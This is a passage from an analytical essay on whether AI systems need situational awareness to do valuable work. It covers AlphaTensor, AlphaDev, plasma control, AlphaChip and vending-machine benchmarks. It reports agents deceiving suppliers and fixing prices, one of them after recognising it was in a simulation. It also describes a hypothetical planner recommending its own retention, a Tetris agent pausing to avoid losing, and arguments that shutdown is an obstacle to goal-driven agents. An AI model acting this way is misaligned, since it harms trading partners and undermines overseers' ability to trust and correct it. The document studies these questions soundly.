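Go doesn't require a program to know who oversees it, and engineers can often arrange practical work so that it doesn't either. Over the past decade they have used AlphaZero, MuZero and related forms of reinforcement learning to write faster algorithms, compress video, cool data centres and control the plasma in a fusion experiment, though people first had to turn each job into something like a game. Some of these systems found solutions that human experts had missed for decades, without any information about their own training or overseers.

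### Multiplying matrices as a single-player game

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example when they run neural networks. Take two 2 × 2 matrices with entries *a*₁ to *a*₄ and *b*₁ to *b*₄, numbered row by row. Their product has the entries

*c*₁ = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₃, *c*₂ = *a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₄, *c*₃ = *a*₃*b*₁ + *a*₄*b*₃, *c*₄ = *a*₃*b*₂ + *a*₄*b*₄.

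Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices the standard way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, but more additions. The saving grows with the size of the matrices because the method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. Each doubling in size requires seven times as many multiplications instead of eight, so multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

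DeepMind's AlphaTensor searches for such shortcuts by playing a game called TensorGame (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022, *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*). The starting position is a cube of numbers, or *tensor*, with a cell for every combination of one *a*, one *b* and one *c*. A cell contains 1 if the product of its *a* and *b* is one of the terms added to get its *c*, and 0 otherwise. For 2 × 2 matrices, the cube has 64 cells, eight of which contain 1.

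In each move, the player specifies one multiplication by choosing three lists of numbers. The list *u* selects a combination of the *a*'s, *v* selects a combination of the *b*'s, and *w* selects the *c*'s that receive the product. The game then subtracts *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ*w*ₖ from every cell (*i*, *j*, *k*) of the cube. The player tries to reduce every cell to zero. If this takes *R* moves, the moves form a correct method with *R* multiplications.

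Strassen's method looks like this as a game:

| Move | Multiplication | Where the result goes | Cells not at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 8 |
| 1 | (*a*₁ + *a*₄)(*b*₁ + *b*₄) | Add to *c*₁ and *c*₄ | 12 |
| 2 | (*a*₃ + *a*₄)*b*₁ | Add to *c*₃, subtract from *c*₄ | 12 |
| 3 | *a*₁(*b*₂ − *b*₄) | Add to *c*₂ and *c*₄ | 12 |
| 4 | *a*₄(*b*₃ − *b*₁) | Add to *c*₁ and *c*₃ | 10 |
| 5 | (*a*₁ + *a*₂)*b*₄ | Add to *c*₂, subtract from *c*₁ | 8 |
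| 6 | (*a*₃ − *a*₁)(*b*₁ + *b*₂) | Add to *c*₄ | 4 |
| 7 | (*a*₂ − *a*₄)(*b*₃ + *b*₄) | Add to *c*₁ | 0 |

The ordinary method clears one cell per move. Strassen's first move clears two cells but puts −1 in six others, and after five moves the cube has as many nonzero cells as at the start. A player who judged moves by how many cells they cleared would not find Strassen's method. Playing TensorGame well, like playing chess well, therefore depends on estimating where a position will lead.

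A player loses one point per move, so Strassen's method scores −7 and the ordinary one −8. A player who reaches the move limit with numbers left in the cube also loses points based on an upper estimate of how many more moves it would take to clear them.

Like AlphaZero, AlphaTensor uses a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search, but it has far more moves to choose from. If each of the 12 numbers in a move for 2 × 2 matrices can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, ways to fill them in. Larger matrices allow more than a trillion. The network therefore proposes a sample of moves, and the search considers only those. The search also uses optimistic estimates of each position instead of averages, because one short game is enough and a bad game wastes only computing time.

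The network receives the current cube, its last few moves and the move number. As with AlphaZero, this input includes nothing about the developers or the purpose of the work.

After about a week of training, AlphaTensor had rediscovered Strassen's method and improved on the best known methods for several matrix sizes. Its most famous result is for 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 7² = 49 multiplications, and nobody had improved on that in 50 years until AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47. In ordinary arithmetic, it cut the multiplications for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

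Fawzi and colleagues then changed the score to include how long each finished method took to run on a particular chip. AlphaTensor found methods that ran faster than Strassen's on an Nvidia graphics chip and on one of Google's TPUs. Methods tuned for one chip did less well on the other. AlphaTensor needed no information about either chip, because the researchers optimised for one at a time and the score depended on how fast methods ran on it.

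### Simpler searches overtook AlphaTensor

Much of AlphaTensor's lead has since gone to programs that learn nothing. *Flip-graph search* starts from a correct method and makes random changes that keep it correct. In the notation of Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂*, the basic change applies to two multiplications that share a factor *A*:

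*A*⊗*B*⊗*C* + *A*⊗*B*′⊗*C*′ = *A*⊗*B*⊗(*C* + *C*′) + *A*⊗(*B*′ − *B*)⊗*C*′.

Each term stands for one move in TensorGame. Both sides have the same total, but a term on the right is sometimes zero, which saves a multiplication. This kind of search soon beat AlphaTensor's record for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2. Medley and colleagues, whose search runs more than a billion steps per second on one graphics chip, found a method for 7 × 7 matrices modulo 2 with 245 multiplications, three fewer than the previous record. A related program improved the known methods for 207 matrix formats, according to *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026).

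The record for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers is 48 multiplications, using a method found by DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and revise programs. AlphaTensor found a method with 47, but it works only modulo 2. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still listed a general method with 47 as an unsolved problem.

The success of flip-graph search weakens the argument that AlphaTensor's results show similar agents could do open-ended research. Flip-graph search set records by making random changes, once people had expressed the problem as a cube of numbers with an exact test for success. Nobody would conclude from those records that random changes could run a research programme. AlphaTensor's results may likewise owe as much to how people set up the problem as to the agent's ability.

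### Sorting routines and video files

AlphaDev, which DeepMind also built on AlphaZero, writes routines that sort very short lists. Larger sorting programs call these routines repeatedly. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) again describes a single-player game. The state consists of the instructions written so far and the contents of the processor's memory after running them on test lists. Each move adds an instruction. The reward depends on whether the lists come out in order and on how long or slow the routine is.

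AlphaDev found a routine that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human routine, and one that sorts five numbers in 42 instead of 46. It made no improvement for four numbers. One of its shortcuts applies where the standard routine finds the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so comparing A with B is enough.

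People translated AlphaDev's sorting routines into C++ and submitted them to a widely used library, whose maintainers reviewed them. For lists of five, they chose a 43-instruction routine over a shorter one because it gave better C++ code. The new code sorted lists of five up to 70 per cent faster, and lists of more than 250,000 about 1.7 per cent faster. In May 2026 the library, which the LLVM Project maintains, still had a sorting function that relies on two of three numbers already being in order. This appears to be the same shortcut AlphaDev found, though the code doesn't mention AlphaDev.

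As with AlphaTensor, simpler methods caught up with AlphaDev. Ullrich and Hack (2025), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, used a systematic search without any learning. On an ordinary notebook computer, it found sorting routines in about a hundredth of the time AlphaDev had taken on a cluster of specialised chips, and one of those routines outperformed the best known. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) timed a plain hand-written routine for sorting three numbers against AlphaDev's. AlphaDev's took about 6 per cent longer, although it is shorter than the hand-written one, which compiles to 18 instructions. Because shorter programs aren't always faster, the result of such a search depends on whether people choose to reward length or speed.

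MuZero's best-known practical job is compressing video. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022) describes training it to decide how coarsely to encode each part of a video. Coarser encoding saves space but loses detail, and the agent has to get the best quality it can without exceeding a target data rate. Some videos are much harder to compress than others, so a fixed standard would make a poor reward. The training software makes compression a contest by comparing each attempt with the agent's own earlier results. At the same quality, the agent's files were on average 6.28 per cent smaller than those from the encoder's standard method. Google then used the system for part of YouTube's traffic.

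### Plasma, cooling, chips and proofs

He and colleagues also list plasma control and chip design among the practical uses of reinforcement learning. These systems draw less on AlphaZero, but they show what happens when the task involves physical equipment or when people disagree about how to measure success.

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a network to control the magnets of the centre's experimental tokamak. The network receives 92 measurements and adjusts the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. Its reward depended on how closely the plasma matched the current, position and shape physicists had specified. On the real device, the network held the plasma in several shapes and once sustained two separate plasmas simultaneously. The main gain was flexibility, since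 engineers normally design a set of separate controllers to do the work of this one network.

An experiment in this tokamak lasts at most a few seconds, and the device then needs time to cool, so the network trained in a simulator. Its designers penalised it for entering conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable. In the real experiments, an ordinary controller formed the plasma first and handed over to the network at a time people had set.

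Google's system for cooling data centres learned from records of real plants, where a mistake could damage equipment. In 2016 a version that only gave recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by about 40 per cent. In 2018 a new version began to control the cooling directly. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and picks the best ones within safety limits set by the operators. Google reported average savings of about 30 per cent. The system also rejects actions whose effects it cannot predict with confidence, so it has a limited model of its own reliability, which KataGo lacks. This is useful because the system cannot learn from thousands of harmless failures. A separate control system checks its instructions, and the operators can take over at any time.

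Google's chip-layout system, now called AlphaChip, places the large blocks of a chip on a grid one at a time. Its reward is higher when the estimated wire length and crowding are lower. In 2021 its developers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts. In 2023 researchers at the University of California San Diego reported that an older method, which makes random changes and keeps mostly those that improve the layout, usually did better. Google replied that the San Diego researchers had not first trained the network on earlier chips, and had used much less computing power than its own team. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, investigated and let it stand with an addendum. Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of its TPUs, but those designs are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check how much it helped. This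 case has the weakest claim to superhuman performance, partly because the reward only approximates what makes a chip good.

AlphaProof has a much firmer test of success because it writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The state is what remains to be proved, a move is the next step in the proof, and Lean accepts or rejects the finished proof. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, general-purpose language models reached gold-medal scores on problems given in ordinary English.

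### What people supplied

In each of these cases, people handled matters that the agent would otherwise have needed information about:

| What people supplied | How it worked in practice | What the agent did not need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded problem | A move in TensorGame can only change the cube | What else its actions might affect, and what its overseers allow |
| A checkable reward | Lean accepts a proof or rejects it | Who wants the result and what would satisfy them |
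| Cheap repeated trials | A simulated plasma can fail any number of times | Which of its mistakes would be permanent |
| Outside decisions to start, stop and use the results | Engineers chose which sorting routine to publish | Whether it is in training or real use, and who can switch it off |

The network that controls the tokamak, for example, has no information about whether its plasma is real. If it had to decide when to take over from the ordinary controller, or when an experiment had become too risky to continue, it would need to know a good deal about the laboratory. The physicists have that knowledge and make those decisions, so the people around the system supply the situational awareness that the work still requires.

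People also shaped the problem in less visible ways. Google DeepMind (2022) credits AlphaTensor's success partly to a network designed for the problem and to methods for generating useful practice data and exploiting symmetries. The researchers made the practice data by adding up random moves, which gave them five million cubes with known solutions. They also decided which numbers a move could contain. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that this choice could rule out good methods, and AlphaTensor cannot revise it.

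These deployments are good evidence for a restricted version of step 4 of the argument in Part 1. A system without situational awareness can do superhuman and valuable technical work if people frame the task, define success and take responsibility for the system's use. None of these systems had to find and frame tasks, so the deployments don't show whether such a system could.

One of AlphaTensor's smaller results shows how people and the program divided the work. Fawzi and colleagues had it look for ways to multiply a vector (a list of numbers) by a *skew-symmetric* matrix, in which each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal, and it solved small cases. They then noticed a pattern in its solutions and proved that it works for a matrix of any size *n*, using (*n* − 1)(*n* + 2)/2 multiplications. For *n* = 10 that is 54, while earlier methods needed about *n*², or 100. AlphaTensor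 could not have stated the general rule, because each game of TensorGame covers only one matrix size.

TensorGame also cannot be used to state the main theoretical question about matrix multiplication, which is how fast the number of arithmetic operations must grow with the size of the matrices. A sequence of moves can show that a method exists, but not that every possible method needs more than some number of operations. Applied repeatedly to blocks, AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method multiplies two *N* × *N* matrices in a number of operations that grows as *N* to the power of about 2.778. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4, as part of a collection of machine-generated mathematics (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*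 (2026), an independent check by Go Check Yourself, rebuilt the Lean version of the proof and ran it through two separate checking programs, which both accepted it. The system behind the new proof could work on statements about every possible method, although it did not have to come up with the question, which mathematicians had been asking for more than 50 years.

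## Whether the game and robot cases extend to business and political strategy

AlphaTensor searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, a task that people had already framed and whose answers a computer could check. Managers and politicians seldom have either advantage. A company has to decide what to sell as well as how to sell it, it cannot repeat a product launch a million times, and its competitors change their plans in response. If step 4 of the argument in Part 1 is right, a system without situational awareness might still do well at business and political strategy.

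### Reasons to expect the results to carry over

People have often been wrong about which human abilities a machine would need for a task. Carlsmith calls the record of such claims "quite poor" and gives examples. Writing complex code and playing StarCraft both seemed to require high-level planning, yet in 2021 it was unclear whether GPT-3 or AlphaStar planned at all. Driving seemed to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but self-driving cars had little of it.

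This record leaves out the claims that turned out to be true, so it is less damning than it looks. If a task requires some human ability, then either no machine does the task or the machines that do it have that ability, and neither outcome is surprising enough for people to remember.

Specialisation is a better reason to expect the results to carry over. Translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require planning, let alone a model of the system's own situation. Factories benefit from specialised workers, and an automated economy might benefit from specialised AI too. Buyers might also avoid planners with strategic awareness because of the risks. Carlsmith expects any such planners to work alongside many systems that lack these properties, and he thinks the planners might never matter much.

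### A chief executive made of four programs

Strategy looks hard to divide among specialists, but Carlsmith sketches how a company might do it. His toy example replaces a chief executive's long-term planning with four programs:

1. A generator proposes plans.
2. A forecaster predicts how each plan would affect the company's long-term earnings.
3. A reviewer predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical.
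4. A divider breaks the chosen plan into tasks for other systems.

None of these programs is trying to raise earnings by legal and ethical means, but the combined system is. Carlsmith therefore holds that the whole can have agentic planning and strategic awareness even if no part has them. This would be intentional, since the designers combined the parts in order to plan.

Similarly, the planning system can recommend keeping itself without having a self-model. Suppose the company could replace it with a cheaper system, and the forecaster has records on both. The forecaster predicts earnings of $52 million if the company keeps the present system and $50 million if it switches, so the present system recommends keeping itself. The forecaster represents the planning system as company equipment, like a delivery van, and does not identify it as the system making the forecast.

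The combination still holds information about itself and uses it to choose a plan, so it has a self-model in the broadest sense. It lacks the self-locating knowledge that Berglund and colleagues require for situational awareness, but in this case having that knowledge wouldn't change the recommendation. This supports step 4, since the company gets strategic advice from a system that doesn't know the advice concerns itself. But it also makes step 4 less comforting, because a planner can apparently favour its own survival without knowing that.

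Dividing the work also lets people do some of it, such as judging whether a plan is legal, which Carlsmith considers a useful check. But he thinks it plausible that companies will come under pressure to automate these steps too, because humans would slow down the rest of the system.

### Why strategy is harder than Go

Carlsmith still gives several reasons to expect planners with strategic awareness, and he puts the most weight on their usefulness. Launching a product or winning an election means steering a complicated, unfamiliar situation towards an outcome with few chances for trial and error. AlphaZero could practise on 44 million games of chess, but a company gets one launch, so it has to predict the consequences from a model of the world that includes what other people will do and what power each of them has. Carlsmith argues that even a system that only answers questions may benefit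 from planning, for example when it decides what data to gather.

He gives two further reasons. The most efficient way to automate many tasks with little training data may be to train one general planner and adapt it to each task. Strategic awareness may also develop unintentionally, because a sophisticated system can infer facts that its designers never meant to reveal.

These arguments show that a strategist needs a broad model of the world, but an AI could in principle have such a model without appearing in it. The agent can be expected to appear in its own model because, like Emmy in *Embedded Agency*, it is part of the situation it plans for. For example, a company's planning system uses some of the company's budget, rivals can study the system, and its owners can retrain or replace it.

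Suppose a political party uses a commercial AI system to decide where to campaign. A rival party can buy the same system, enter the same polling data and read the recommendation in advance. The best plan may then be a less predictable one, as in poker. To calculate this, the system would need to take into account that an opponent can run a copy of it. Shin Jin-seo benefited from the same kind of access when he studied KataGo's analysis before their match.

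A campaign manager could supply the missing fact by telling the system to pick at random among districts that are almost equally good. Engineers did much the same for AlphaTensor and the tokamak controller by handling everything outside the task, but nobody was trying to outwit them. The campaign manager would have to keep anticipating what the rival party might exploit, and the system would plan as if any weakness she missed did not exist.

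### A chess program and an overturned board

The central question in an online debate about long projects was whether chess programs are a fair comparison. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that being good at long, difficult tasks is more or less the same as having goals. He says an AI "wants" an outcome, in a purely behavioural sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. By this definition, an ordinary blender does not want to blend apples, but one that crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in might. He argues that the real world is so full of surprises that a system can complete a long project only by repeatedly finding ways around obstacles, and warns that people trying to shut the system down would be another obstacle.

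In the comments under the post, a reader objected that chess programs make excellent long plans without wanting to win. If someone flips the board over or refuses to move the program's pieces, the program does nothing, because it has no information that a game is taking place in the real world. The reader argued that if the program still counts as wanting to win, then "wanting" in this sense doesn't predict how a system behaves in the real world, and if it doesn't count, then a system can make long plans without wanting anything.

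Another reader replied that the program pursues wins only within the space it operates in. Given its inputs and outputs, perhaps no amount of training could give it situational awareness. The reader contrasted it with a model that has learned from all of humanity's data and can output any text. If developers trained that model extremely hard never to lose at chess, it could find ways to avoid losing by acting in the outside world.

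The objector expected the result to be an ordinary general model that was also very good at chess, unless its trainers deliberately rewarded tricks such as threatening opponents. The other reader conceded that the example was badly specified, because the model might refuse to play. A third person agreed that refusing is the easiest way never to lose, and recalled a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing.

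The Tetris program did not need situational awareness to discover pausing. It could press the pause button, and its objective did not count pausing as a failure. So a system can find an unintended strategy without knowing anything about itself, as long as its available actions allow the strategy and its objective scores it well. A system's information about itself matters when the obstacle is something that would happen to the system, such as being switched off.

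Other commenters thought Soares's definition too weak to support his warning. They argued that a language model that suggests good ways to achieve one goal can do so for another when the user changes the prompt, so the user still controls what it pursues. One reply was that the danger might lie in the whole system, including the software that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step. Carlsmith's example of a chief executive illustrates the same point.

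A later review on the same page as Soares's post found little new in it but stated its main idea well. Language models don't try hard to achieve long-term goals of their own, which reassures people who worry about AI. But investors who want an AI that can found and run a company see this as a problem to solve, and solving it would remove the reason for reassurance.

Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue on philosophical grounds that AlphaZero could not turn into a general agent by itself. In their view, an agent can learn new beliefs, but a new desire must come from an existing desire or an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. A general agent needs *productive* desires, which can direct behaviour in many contexts, and they hold that an agent cannot derive these from unproductive desires like those of a board-game program.

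One could object that a desire to win at chess could direct behaviour in many contexts if the agent believed that things outside the board affected the result. It might then have a reason to acquire faster computers. On this view, AlphaZero stays narrow mainly because of limits on what it can learn, as the second commenter said, and less because of its desires. Whether or not the objection is right, Jebari and Lundborg's argument gives little support to step 4. They accept that people could create a general agent on purpose, and a company might do so by training one to increase its profits. Their argument does not address how much such an agent would have to know about itself.

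### What an automated shop needs to know about itself

A small shop is a manageable example because most of its decisions are simple. Andon Labs tests AI agents on a simulated vending-machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how the agent manages stock, orders and prices for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers and paying daily fees. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent, and deliveries can be late.

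The agents are language models, which read and write text in fragments called tokens. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the instructions set a price of $100 per million tokens the agent writes. The agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a year-long run, which costs $6,000 to $10,000. The software trims the agent's record of past messages when it exceeds 69,000 tokens, so the agent has tools for keeping notes and reminders.

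The table sorts some decisions that such a shop might face by the facts about the agent that affect them:

| Decision | Relevant facts about the agent | What designers could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| What to charge for cola in hot weather | None | Nothing needed |
| How much to reorder | None | Nothing needed |
| Whether to haggle further with a supplier | What its tokens cost; how often its haggling works | Limit the number of emails |
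| What to write in its notes | When it will lose its record of earlier messages | Save important records automatically |
| Whether to pay a new supplier in advance | How often it misjudges suppliers | Set a spending limit |
| Whether to promise regular orders for a year | What it will do later; whether the owner will still be using it | Forbid long contracts |
| Whether to believe a customer's story and give a discount | That customers may try tricks that work on AI systems | Block the tricks they can foresee |
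| Whether to agree prices with a competitor | Who is responsible for it and what they allow | Forbid such agreements |

Take the decision to haggle. Another exchange with a supplier might use 20,000 tokens, which cost $2. If it succeeds, the agent saves 5 cents on each of 200 cans, or $10. With a probability of success *p*, the exchange is worthwhile when

10*p* > 2,

so *p* must be greater than 0.2. An agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time should write the email, and one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time should not. The agent needs to know the price of tokens and its own success rate only if they vary, as the A1 robot's load does.

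Pricing and reordering probably make up most of a shop's routine work, and a system built like AlphaZero could plausibly learn them from simulated sales. Most other decisions have a tolerable substitute, although each rule in the last column costs the shop some profit. For example, a ban on long contracts also rules out good ones. The discount is the hardest case for designers because customers can keep inventing new stories, much as attackers kept finding new ways to beat KataGo.

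IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a real shop. Claude could research suppliers and manage prices and stock, but the first phase made no profit because its mistakes and exploitable discounts added up. Leading language models can recognise that they are AI systems, so this knowledge evidently isn't enough to run a shop well. A model of its own reliability, such as an estimate of how easily customers could talk it into a bad deal, might have helped Claude more.

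The shop did better in a second phase. The experimenters had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once, so the result does not show which change helped.

### Results from simulated and real shops

Early trials of language models running real businesses were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run with six language models. The machines had more than 500 users and total sales of just over $14,000, before costs. Futurism describes another trial, in which one agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices and a second acted as chief executive. The business started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

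Simulated results have improved quickly. Each agent in Vending-Bench 2 starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance at the end of the year. On an earlier leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with $7,204 and Gemini 3 Pro had $5,478. By September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported these averages (to the nearest $100):

| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
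|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 | 18 |

These averages come from only a few runs per model. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5, so Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.7 may be due to chance.

Competition between agents brings the simulation a little closer to business strategy. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three models ran competing machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four contests against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. None of these models fixed prices, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept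 goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of not mentioning duplicate shipments.

Some agents also recognised that the business was not real. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation and could use this to justify its conduct. In one contest it agreed to fix prices and charged about 34 per cent more for its main drinks. Its awareness of the simulation met part of Berglund and colleagues' definition of situational awareness, which requires a model to recognise which stage of development or use it is in.

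It is unclear whether this awareness made the agent more or less successful. An agent that concludes its suppliers are imaginary has less reason to treat them honestly, and dishonesty may raise its score in a simulation. A real supplier could stop dealing with the shop or sue it. High scores in these tests are therefore good evidence that language models can manage stock and negotiate over a long period, but weaker evidence that they could keep a real business going.

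The newest models do not always earn the most, either. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning-effort setting. None of these comparisons varies only what an agent knows about itself, so they cannot show how much its performance depends on that knowledge.

### Separating ability from self-knowledge

Language models are now the leading agents for open-ended work, and they learn from large amounts of text, including discussions of AI. As they get better at running a business, they also tend to know more about systems like themselves. Carlsmith anticipated this in 2021, when he wrote that training on internet text seems ill-suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic situation. Agents in Vending-Bench 2 are also told what their tokens cost, how much they can remember and that no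 user will step in to help.

Researchers could separate the two by training a pair of models from scratch. One would learn from text without any discussion of AI systems. The other would learn from text that had lost the same number of documents on comparable subjects, such as another technology. Both would then run the shop, and the comparison would be

effect of text about AI = control model's balance − filtered model's balance.

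If the control model earned $11,000 and the filtered model $10,800, with a margin of $2,000, this would suggest that running a simulated shop requires little knowledge about AI. If the filtered model earned $6,000, the result would be harder to interpret, because removing documents about AI also removes information about software and business, and that loss might explain the lower earnings.

The researchers would also need to test the filtered model for situational awareness after training. Carlsmith points out that a sophisticated system can infer an important fact from a seemingly unrelated source. A model that had never read about AI might still work out from the shop's instructions that it was a computer program that someone had put in charge. Its success would then not show that the work can be done without such knowledge.

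### The era of experience

Another way to separate ability from self-knowledge is to build a general agent that doesn't learn from human text. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) proposes a return to the kind of learning that produced AlphaZero. It is by David Silver, who led the research behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that agents trained this way did not move from simulations, which have closed problems and one precise reward, to the real world, where problems are open-ended and there are many seemingly ill-defined rewards. Language models took over because they could handle a much wider range of tasks, but in Silver and Sutton's view, these models lost AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge that no human has.

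The proposed agents would learn continuously over months or years, act through computers and instruments, and plan with a world model. Their rewards would come from measurable results such as profit, sales or exam marks. If a user asked for help getting fit, a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would then adjust the reward based on how satisfied the user said they were.

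Silver and Sutton count such an agent's awareness of its environment as a safety benefit. For example, it could learn to work around faulty hardware, or notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it. Both abilities could involve a self-model. If the faulty hardware is part of the agent, the agent needs information about its own body, and to respond to people's distress it has to connect the distress with something it did. Neither case clearly requires situational awareness. The agent might learn that complaints predict a lower reward, much as the A1 learned to respond to a slippery floor, without representing the people complaining as its overseers.

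However, the proposed design gives the agent a reason to learn about its overseers. Its world model predicts future rewards, and users' feedback changes how the system calculates those rewards, so the model will often predict better if it includes the users and their influence. AlphaZero had no such incentive because the rules for winning stayed the same during training. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act independently for long periods, and that agents may be harder to interpret if they move away from human ways of thinking.

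Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Three of the people who joined Silver had worked with him on AlphaStar. As of June, the company had no product (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

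*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describes the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent is to discover everything, from basic motor skills to new science, through its own actions "in a world built to teach it". If this works, the agent will not have learned about AI by reading what people write about it. Its designers could also leave themselves, their company and its computers out of the world it learns in. The agent would then be much closer than any game program to the system that step 4 needs, which has a rich model of the world that does not include itself.

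Sutton, who has founded a separate company called Oak Lab, holds a view that makes this approach look less promising. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his cofounder argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations of it. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, an agent running a real company will have to keep learning in the real world, where it can encounter its owners, its rivals and the effects of its own hardware.

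Ineffable's agent would support step 4 if it became good at open-ended work and tests found no situational awareness. If it developed situational awareness, researchers would still need to test whether the work depended on it, for example by altering the relevant activations.
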